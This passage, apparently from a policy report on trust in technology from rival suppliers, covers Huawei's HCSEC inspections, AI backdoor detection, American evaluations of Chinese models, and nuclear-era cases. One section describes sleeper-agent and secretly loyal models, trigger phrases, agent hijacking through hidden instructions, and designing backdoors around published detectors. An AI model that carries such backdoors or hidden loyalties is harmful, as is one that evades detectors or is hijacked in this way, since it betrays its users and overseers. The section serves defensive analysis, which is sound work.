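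False alarms mostly hurt honest suppliers. If the 90% test also flagged a fifth of clean products, a product that passed would still carry a risk of only 3.0%. But the test would flag 340 of the 1,000 products, and 160 of those would be clean.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain has run perhaps the best public test of how far a supplier's openness can reassure a suspicious customer. British telephone companies used a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried about its use in critical networks. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where engineers could examine its products and their source code.

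Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the work, and auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. In 2018 the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations. An oversight board of officials and industry representatives, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported annually on the results.

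In two early reports, the *HCSEC Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* and the *HCSEC Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the board told the government that the centre had given assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated".

The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* records that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. When Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, every package was larger than before. Huawei also couldn't build the same product twice and get the same binary, so the centre couldn't confirm that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Thompson's argument applied here in practice, although the obstacle was disorder rather than a trick. The board reduced its verdict to "limited assurance".

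A year later, the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* said that the centre had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and that there had been no material progress on the earlier complaints. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security component, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but appeared to include code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers had given a function a name that suggested it was safe, but written it to call an unsafe one.

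The NCSC attributed the flaws to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted that judgement, and Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. But an intruder can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and a supplier that wanted deniable access could leave some of its mistakes in place. The inspectors showed that the products were insecure but could not rule out that someone in China wanted the flaws to remain.

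By 2020 the centre had matched eight builds to their source code, which the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) took as evidence that inspectors had examined the software in those products. Each match still required special effort. Huawei was also maintaining so many versions that the centre had to analyse five versions of a single 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei also kept issuing patches that changed a large part of a product, and its fix for one set of critical flaws introduced another major problem.

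The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei had repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but that the overall quality of its software had not improved. The board never revisited its earlier verdict. IT World Canada pointed out that the 2019 report did not address whether Chinese law could force Huawei to help Beijing's intelligence agencies, a question that examining source code could not have answered.

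In January 2020 the British government decided to let operators keep using equipment from high-risk suppliers, under restrictions that included the centre's continuing work. In July it instead ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The inspectors had not found a backdoor in the meantime, but in May the United States had tightened its rules on chips made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign some products around other components, and the NCSC was concerned that it would be unable to provide enough assurance about them. The United States had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so this technical concern may not have been the only reason.

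The centre was still useful because it showed British operators where their networks were weak, and the NCSC said even limited assurance would have been impossible without it. But although Huawei cooperated for ten years, with a large market at stake, its customer still couldn't be confident about products the centre had not yet examined.

### Finding planted behaviour in AI models

Inspectors can test an AI model by asking it questions, but they can't try every input that might trigger planted behaviour. Several teams have therefore looked for signs of such behaviour inside the model. A Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

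A true detection rate of 87.8% would reduce a 20% suspicion to about 3.0%, low enough for the recipient in the example to accept. But the scanner was tested on only 41 models, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 95%, and the recipient needs at least 80%. These models also had the easiest kind of backdoor to find, one that always produces the same output. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

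The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from late 2025, has about a trillion.

It may be easier to detect planted behaviour as it starts than to find the trigger beforehand. Researchers have trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. These scored above 99%, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. A recipient running the model on its own computers could use such a classifier as an alarm, but it would still have to accept that the model might stop working properly in a crisis.

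Partial clues can also help investigators find a hidden trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts similar to the trigger. In a small model with a trigger based on the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of those phrases set off the planted behaviour, but an investigator could have used them to narrow the search.

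Secret loyalties seem harder to find. In the tests reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors could only converse with the models. Even when the instructions named the party that the model might favour, the loyal behaviour appeared in only 40% to 70% of the conversations, depending on the model. The auditors' prompts were so extreme that one clean model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A recipient therefore could not use such answers to distinguish loyal models from clean ones.

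Much of this research is very small in scale. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), for instance, tested its method on one model and 40 responses. In nearly all these experiments, researchers also looked for backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted, often of a well-known type. A state that wanted to hide something could study the published detectors and design around them. If that reduced a 90% detection rate to 60%, the remaining risk would go back up to 9.1%.

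A recipient with its own copy of the weights can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that ordinary safety training doesn't do this reliably, but that specialised retraining improved removal in the models tested, even when the researchers didn't know the trigger.

### What American evaluators found in Chinese models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and American companies have adopted them widely. This makes the United States a suspicious recipient, although its own developers are ahead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published several evaluations of these models. They contain strong evidence of political bias and weak security, but no finding of a deliberate backdoor.

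NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would derail them from their task. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The first weakness is called agent hijacking, and NIST explains that an attacker exploits it by hiding instructions in an email or web page. Any attacker can do this, so the weakness gives DeepSeek no special access.

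Not all later models have been so weak. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was possibly more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models. This difference would be surprising if all Chinese developers were deliberately leaving the same weakness in their models.

There is also clear evidence of bias. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used different questions, found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of such claims in Chinese and 7% in English.

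Chinese law requires models to reflect official values, so some of the bias in Chinese models is probably intended, but it is hardly hidden. Bias can also arise without anyone planting it. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also came closer to Beijing's positions when questioned in Chinese instead of English. The models may have picked this up from censored Chinese text.

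In May 2026, the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 coding trials on four Chinese models and one American one, and found something closer to the pattern of a sleeper agent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for a government agency than for a neutral user. The American model's code was more secure for government users.

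Booz Allen acknowledged that this was not evidence of backdoors or deliberate insertion, and suggested that training data and the methods used to steer the models' answers could be responsible. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and wants Washington to block Chinese models from government systems by default, so other teams should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

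Direct claims of a backdoor are rare. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* says researchers found what looked like an intentionally hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. This appears to refer to code on the login page of DeepSeek's website, which would make it a case of data being sent to China. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers doesn't use that page. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says nobody has produced solid evidence of the hidden backdoors that officials fear in the models themselves.

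This is only mildly reassuring. CAISI's published findings cover how capable the models are, how easily attackers can manipulate them and how closely they follow the party line. They don't describe a systematic search for hidden triggers. If such evaluations would catch only one backdoor in ten, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of a backdoor from 20% to just 18.4%.

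## Why did the Soviet Union turn down American offers on atomic energy and missile defence?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put its atomic industry under an international authority and eventually to give up the bombs. In the 1980s President Reagan offered to share a missile defence that American scientists had not yet built. The Soviet Union turned down both offers. Many of the records, including some Soviet ones, are now open, so we can compare what the two governments told each other with what their officials said in private.

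### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The plants that make fuel for atomic power stations can also make material for bombs, so a treaty that merely banned the bomb would have left any country with an atomic industry close to having a bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) tried to solve this problem for the State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants who wrote it.

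The consultants did not think inspectors alone could police rival national industries. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still do research and operate power stations under licence, using fuel from the Authority. This would have made inspection much easier, because any national plant doing dangerous work would be illegal and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

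The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants hoped that if the arrangement collapsed, no state would be without plants while a rival had them. This would lower L, the term in the acceptance rule for the loss when a deal goes bad. The protection would have been uneven, though, because only the United States had people who had already built a bomb.

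The plan relied partly on denaturing, or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon. Other scientists soon criticised this as impractical, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped.

The United States would reveal its knowledge and hand over its plants in stages. The first stage would give other governments the information they needed just to discuss the plan. In a letter published with the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee estimated that this information might save a capable country as much as a year of a five-year bomb programme. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and left Washington to decide that later, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation".

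### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be what he called a "messenger boy" and changed the plan. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch's most important change was to add fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He also left much of the mining and refining to private industry.

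Baruch wanted quick punishment because he feared that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He gave this warning in his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working, with penalties in place. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union, which had no such weapon and was being asked not to build one, could reasonably have asked for more than words too.

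Even the last step was vaguer than it sounded. Baruch had told the Commission that the United States was ready to destroy the bomb if the world joined a pact. But according to notes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Admiral Turner reminded the American delegation that it had made no definite commitment to destroy its stocks.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the order of the stages gave Washington a "hidden U.S. veto". They read the plan as requiring a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up much, so the United States could take the information and then abandon the process with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington wanted information on both before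 deciding whether to continue.

The speech itself was less definite. Baruch made a survey of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's earliest tasks, but he left the exact stages to be set in the Authority's charter, so a Soviet negotiator could have tried to bargain for a better order. Moscow would still have had reason to worry, because if the deal collapsed after the survey, the United States could start making bombs again and would still know where the Soviet Union's uranium was.

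American officials worried about their own secrets for much the same reason, and each government wanted the other to take an irreversible step first. According to one paper in the Office of the Historian's collection, anything the United States revealed would help other countries catch up, so how much it disclosed should depend on the agreed safeguards.

### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept to the agreement. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

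This would have left the United States exposed. It would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably find a secret programme elsewhere, and the Soviet Union was already running one. Washington also counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because the US army was much smaller than during the war.

However, the United States would have lost less than it seemed, because Gromyko's ban would have left it with its plants and experts, and its arsenal was tiny. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman was shocked by the number when he learned it the following year.

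The Soviet position moved a little that autumn, as the historian David Holloway describes from cables in Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system.

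At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The idea of trading peaceful atomic help for restraint on weapons returned in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

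### Would Stalin have accepted a better plan?

The unfair sequence was probably not the main obstacle, because better negotiators might have fixed it. They could have matched each Soviet disclosure with the closure of an American plant, or put some of the bombs under international guard at the start. But the two governments would still have had to agree on what each step was worth. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is especially hard when the sides disagree about how strong they are. In 1946 the Americans didn't know how far the Soviet programme had got, and Stalin had good reason not to tell them.

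Inspection was a deeper difficulty. Stalin opposed letting any foreign inspectors into the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to Soviet survival. Inspectors searching for a secret bomb programme would have had to learn where the Soviet Union kept its most important laboratories, mines and factories, and it had no bomb of its own to deter an attack on them.

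Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November need not contradict this, since he could have used his veto to control any body within the Security Council system, and Skobeltsyn had complained about how weak the Soviet position looked. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took care over the negotiations, but Holloway does not take this as a sign that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

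The Soviet Union also had grounds to distrust a majority at the United Nations, as the final vote showed. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the argument over the veto was beside the point, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree. That seems right for serious violations, but the Authority would also have made routine decisions about where to build plants and which licences to grant, and it would have supplied the fuel for power stations. A majority friendly to Washington could have held back Soviet atomic energy without accusing Moscow of a violation.

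The last explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, so the flaws in Baruch's plan can't have caused it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. After so long, Gromyko may have been making an old failure look inevitable, but his account fits the dates.

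Under the acceptance rule, this explanation matters more than the others. If Stalin thought that having his own bomb within a few years was worth at least as much as an honest deal, then no risk was worth taking, and no amount of fairness or inspection would have been enough. The deal also offered him less than the Americans supposed, because his spies had already obtained much of the plutonium bomb's design. The Soviet secret police had also printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of how it built the weapon.

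Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances might have led to a deal, such as equal military strength, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 followed by more accommodating successors. They also caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the historian Shane Maddock believes Baruch designed the plan to be an "obvious propaganda ploy". They disagree, and suggest that Baruch wanted credit for the plan, protection against Soviet cheating, and a role for private business. If Maddock is right, we can learn little from the Soviet refusal about how a rival would respond to a sincere offer.

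Both views may be partly right, because different people shaped the plan at different times. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants who designed it believed in it. But they also say that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda, and that Baruch's team would accept only a deal requiring no substantial American compromise. A suspicious official in Moscow would have been right to doubt that Washington would carry out the plan, even if its designers would gladly have done so.

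### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 helped preserve this balance by limiting defences against missiles. In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was meant to stop incoming missiles, partly with weapons in space. Within a week he suggested that a future president could offer the same defence to the Soviet Union.

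Soviet leaders feared that an American shield would only need to stop the warheads that survived an American first strike. If the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 90% of them, 1,000 would survive. A shield that could stop 500 would let the other 500 through. If a treaty had first cut the Soviet force to 6,000, only 600 would survive and 100 would get through. With a force of 5,000, only 500 would survive and the shield could stop them all. A modest shield can therefore become much more dangerous as arsenals shrink.

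In 1987, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued that cutting each side to 6,000 warheads could in theory let the United States create an effective nuclear shield, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*.

Equal missile shields might not have removed the danger. Each country could hope to strike first and stop the other's weakened reply, which would give both more reason to attack in a crisis. Reagan's solution was to eliminate ballistic missiles altogether. But the Soviet Union would have had to give up its main protection against American power while the United States developed a new technology it promised to share later.

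The CIA's analysts thought Moscow had little confidence that it could compete in space-based defences for at least the next decade. Soviet negotiators also feared that the United States might deploy a system suddenly, before it had finished testing. They cited the atomic bombs of 1945 as a precedent.

### The White House study of sharing

In December 1985 George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, suggested that the two governments could jointly control defences in space. An interagency group studied the idea, and in the summer of 1986 Poindexter, the national security adviser, told the president in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets* that it was unsuitable.

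Poindexter argued that, depending on how joint control worked, the Soviet Union might be able to covertly prevent the system from operating as intended. It might also learn enough to develop countermeasures. Usually it is the recipient who fears that the supplier has kept a way to disable the technology, but here the supplier was worried that the recipient would gain one.

The group also drew up ten criteria for judging any method of sharing:

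- Five concerned strategy. The method had to fit American strategy, be verifiable and keep a crisis stable. It could not weaken America's allies or alliances, harm its intelligence services, or undermine its ability to build an effective defence. It also had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority.
- Four concerned technology. The method had to fit American policy on technology transfer, give both sides access to advances "where appropriate", be technically possible, and be invulnerable to circumvention or countermeasures.
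- One concerned cost. Sharing could not make the defence cost more than the benefits the United States would get from it.

Each of these requirements was sensible from the American side, but they were very hard to satisfy together. To believe that the missile defence system wasn't meant to give the United States superiority, Soviet officers would have needed to know a good deal about how it worked. The same knowledge would have helped them find ways to defeat it.

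American policy on technology transfer was another obstacle, since it existed largely to keep advanced technology out of Soviet hands. The CIA listed microelectronics, advanced sensors and computers among the fields in which the Soviet Union would have to advance to build anything like SDI. To let Soviet engineers use American advances in these fields, the United States would have had to make an exception to the policy or change it.

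Real joint control also conflicted with the requirement that sharing must not undermine an effective defence. Joint control would have given the Soviet Union little protection unless Moscow could stop the system from working, but then Washington couldn't have relied on the system in a war with Moscow.

Poindexter described a range of methods, from sharing research results to sharing the system's technology. Sharing research results would have kept more secrets but provided little reassurance. Sharing the system's technology would have been much more convincing but much harder to reconcile with the other criteria. He did not tell Reagan that sharing was impossible, and his staff planned to study other methods, including other forms of shared control. But the White House was still looking for a workable method only a few months before Reagan made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev in person.

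### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Gorbachev opened by proposing to halve both countries' strategic weapons and to eliminate their longer-range intermediate missiles in Europe. In return, both sides would keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories.

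That afternoon Reagan offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence alongside the elimination of ballistic missiles. He also reminded Gorbachev that in 1946 the United States had offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control although it "could have dictated to the whole world".

Gorbachev said he could not take the idea of sharing missile defence seriously. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which an American notetaker drafted, he complained that Washington would not give the Soviet Union "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". He said sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew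 what it contained.

Gorbachev may have been exaggerating about the milk factories, but Reagan had suspended export licences for oil and gas equipment in 1981, after Poland declared martial law. It was reasonable for Gorbachev to treat a refusal to sell ordinary goods as evidence that Washington would not share SDI. Suppose he had initially thought there was a 30% chance that it would. Suppose also that a government willing to share SDI would refuse to sell such goods 20% of the time, and an unwilling government 80% of the time. A refusal should then lower his estimate to 0.06/0.62, or about 10%.

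The conclusion depends on why Washington refused to sell ordinary goods. Reagan said the United States would share SDI out of self-interest, because a defence that everyone had would threaten no one. Selling oil equipment offered no such advantage, and withholding it put pressure on Moscow over Poland. If a government willing to share SDI would still refuse to sell ordinary goods 60% of the time, Gorbachev's belief that the United States would share SDI should fall only to about 24%. The United States could have tested his argument without giving up much by relaxing some export controls, the kind of small first gesture that Kydd recommends.

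The next morning Reagan spoke of a binding treaty to share research that showed promise for defence. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session also records him admitting that it would do no good to assure Gorbachev that the United States had no hostile aims, because Gorbachev would have only the president's word for it.

A treaty would have been more credible than Reagan's word, but it would still have faced the commitment problem, because a later administration would probably have had to hand over the technology. Walter Mondale, Reagan's opponent in the 1984 election, had said in a debate that he sharply disagreed with sharing such advanced technology with the Soviet Union. Treaties can also end. The ABM Treaty was of unlimited duration, but it let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in 2002 under President George W.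 Bush.

Reagan also meant different things by "sharing" at different times. On the first day he promised to share the benefits of defences, and on the second day to share research. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session records him offering to make the defence itself available to the Soviet side if it wanted it. The difference matters because a country that receives research papers may still need ten years and a new electronics industry to build anything from them.

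In that session Gorbachev asked why he should sign up "blindly" to SDI, and suggested negotiating about defences after ten years. He and Reagan were by that point discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev kept insisting that testing be confined to laboratories and Reagan refused, so they left without an agreement. Gorbachev told reporters that only a madman would accept the American terms, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

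Gorbachev had told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern for the Soviet Union at present, and that Moscow would find a different and cheaper response. In private, Soviet leaders took it more seriously. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), held in the National Security Archive, records their meeting two days later. Gorbachev called for special attention to a possible response, and said that after offering to eliminate all nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union should have received "complete guarantees of our security". Yegor Ligachev said the Americans dreamed of using SDI to disarm the Soviet Union. The notes are not a neutral assessment of the threat, since the participants were also praising Gorbachev's performance and planning a propaganda campaign. But they do suggest that the fear of American superiority was not just a negotiating position.

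### Where verification would have helped

Better verification could have met some of the objections on both sides. In 1946, the sequence Gromyko proposed could have been less dangerous for the United States if inspectors had been in place to look for secret Soviet work before the Americans destroyed their bombs. Inspectors could also have shown Moscow whether the Americans had destroyed them. In 1986, verification could have confirmed that both sides were scrapping their missiles. Monitors might also have spotted a forbidden test in space, though not what scientists were doing in a laboratory.

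Inspection could have done much less to settle who controlled the Authority, and it could not have changed Stalin's wish for a bomb. Inspectors in 1986 also could not have verified what an American president would do in 1996.

Inspection was part of the problem. Joint inspections might have reassured the Americans that nobody had tampered with a shared missile defence, but they would also have shown Soviet engineers how the system worked, which was Poindexter's other worry. The Soviet Union had faced a similar choice in 1946, when it could not prove that it had no secret programme without revealing the places it most wanted to protect.

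Soviet attitudes to inspection changed between the two offers. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country, whereas Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviets would want verification "three times more" than the Americans. Gorbachev still did not believe Reagan's promise to share missile defence technology, but in December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. Each country could watch the other destroy its weapons, and neither had to rely on receiving a technology years later.

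## What happened to states that came to depend on a foreign supplier?

Most countries with nuclear power stations buy enriched uranium abroad, and most have received it without serious trouble. South Korea, for instance, runs more than two dozen power reactors and imports all its enriched uranium. But governments that want their own enrichment plants still cite a few supply failures decades later.

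The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made civil nuclear help part of a bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they got an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement*. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty doesn't oblige any particular country to sell anything, so a state that can't get fuel has grounds to complain but can't use the treaty to force a sale.

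Suppliers also had doubts, because civil nuclear assistance can help a country develop nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving this assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann says even training scientists raises the risk.

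Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig, in his own research, attributes the danger to a narrower class of help, such as enrichment technology. Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has more reason to seek civil nuclear help.

Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that the link between nuclear energy and weapons programmes is overstated. A nuclear energy programme gives a country useful skills, but it also attracts scrutiny and makes sanctions more damaging. He and Fuhrmann could both be partly right. If civil help tripled a country's chance of starting a weapons programme from 1% to 3%, 97% of recipients would still never start one. But if Miller is right, the bargain works partly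 because suppliers can hurt a country that depends on them, which is what recipients fear.

### India's reactors at Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply low-enriched uranium to a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, until 1993. India agreed to use only American fuel there until then and to accept safeguards, which are inspections to confirm that nobody diverts the fuel to weapons.

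India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, not from Tarapur, but that reactor used American heavy water. Senator John Glenn said at a hearing (U.S. Senate, 1980) that Washington had warned India four years before the test not to use American materials in any nuclear explosive.

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. After a two-year grace period, the law required American regulators to refuse fuel to any country that had not put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India would not do that, and the 1963 agreement did not require it.

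The fuel was already arriving late. Washington delayed a consignment of 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 while Congress considered the bill, according to a statement in the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of India's parliament. In January 1978 President Carter promised the Indian parliament that the fuel would come.

Two years later the regulators rejected licences for another 38 tons, and Carter overruled them. He telephoned half a dozen senators to save the sale, according to ThePrint. Congress could block the sale only if both houses voted to do so. The House of Representatives did, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46.

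By April 1981, only one of the two shipments had arrived. That month the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained the dispute to the Lok Sabha (*Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). India held that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. When India asked for an assurance of future supplies, American officials replied formally that the agreement made one unnecessary, but said informally that supplies would not be easy to get. They then suggested ending the agreement amicably.

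Carter seems to have meant his promise, but the decision was not his alone. The case resembles the type shift that Patell and Guest describe, except that India's own test did much to cause the shift.

India also had some leverage. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told the senators that Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. If the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would consider itself free to do what it liked with that plutonium. Rowen called this a hostage situation and thought "blackmail" was not too strong a word.

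In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over as Tarapur's fuel supplier, with the rest of the 1963 agreement unchanged. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records that France accepted India's right to reprocess the used fuel but wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, as the Americans had wanted. It also records that India refused and that Rao said the French could accept the old terms or stay out. French fuel arrived in May 1983.

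France stopped supplying Tarapur after the agreement ended in 1993, because the main exporting countries had by then adopted a rule much like the American one. India bought fuel from China in 1995 and later from Russia. India never put all its facilities under safeguards. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar, 2019) finds that even Carter's warmly received visit to India in 1978 achieved little of substance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the United States reopened nuclear trade with India in 2008, using a waiver Congress had authorised in 2006.

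### Iran's share of Eurodif

Eurodif, a company based in France, let several countries pay for one enrichment plant and share its output, while only France handled the technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

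Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, but Iran broke off the arrangement first. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran and France argued about the money until the end of 1991, when they settled on a total repayment of $1.6 billion. That works out at roughly 3% a year on the loan, about half the rate of American inflation over the period.

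By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. In July 1991 its last-minute request for the uranium stopped the French and Iranian foreign ministers from signing an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Iran had no working nuclear power station at the time. France refused the request, saying the old contract had expired in 1990.

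Iran remained an indirect owner of 10% of Eurodif, through its 40% share of a company that held 25% of the business. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. By 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions. In a statement (IAEA, *INFCIRC/785*), Iran complained that France was still illegally holding 50 tonnes of its unenriched uranium.

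Iranian officials say that France withheld the enriched uranium under American pressure, and that Iran can never again rely only on foreign suppliers. The Washington Institute's *Enrichment Consortium No Panacea* suggests that they also want to keep the option of building a weapon. Eurodif is weak evidence that suppliers abandon customers who keep their contracts, because Iran didn't keep its contract. It is better evidence that owning part of a plant gives little protection if the plant is in another country.

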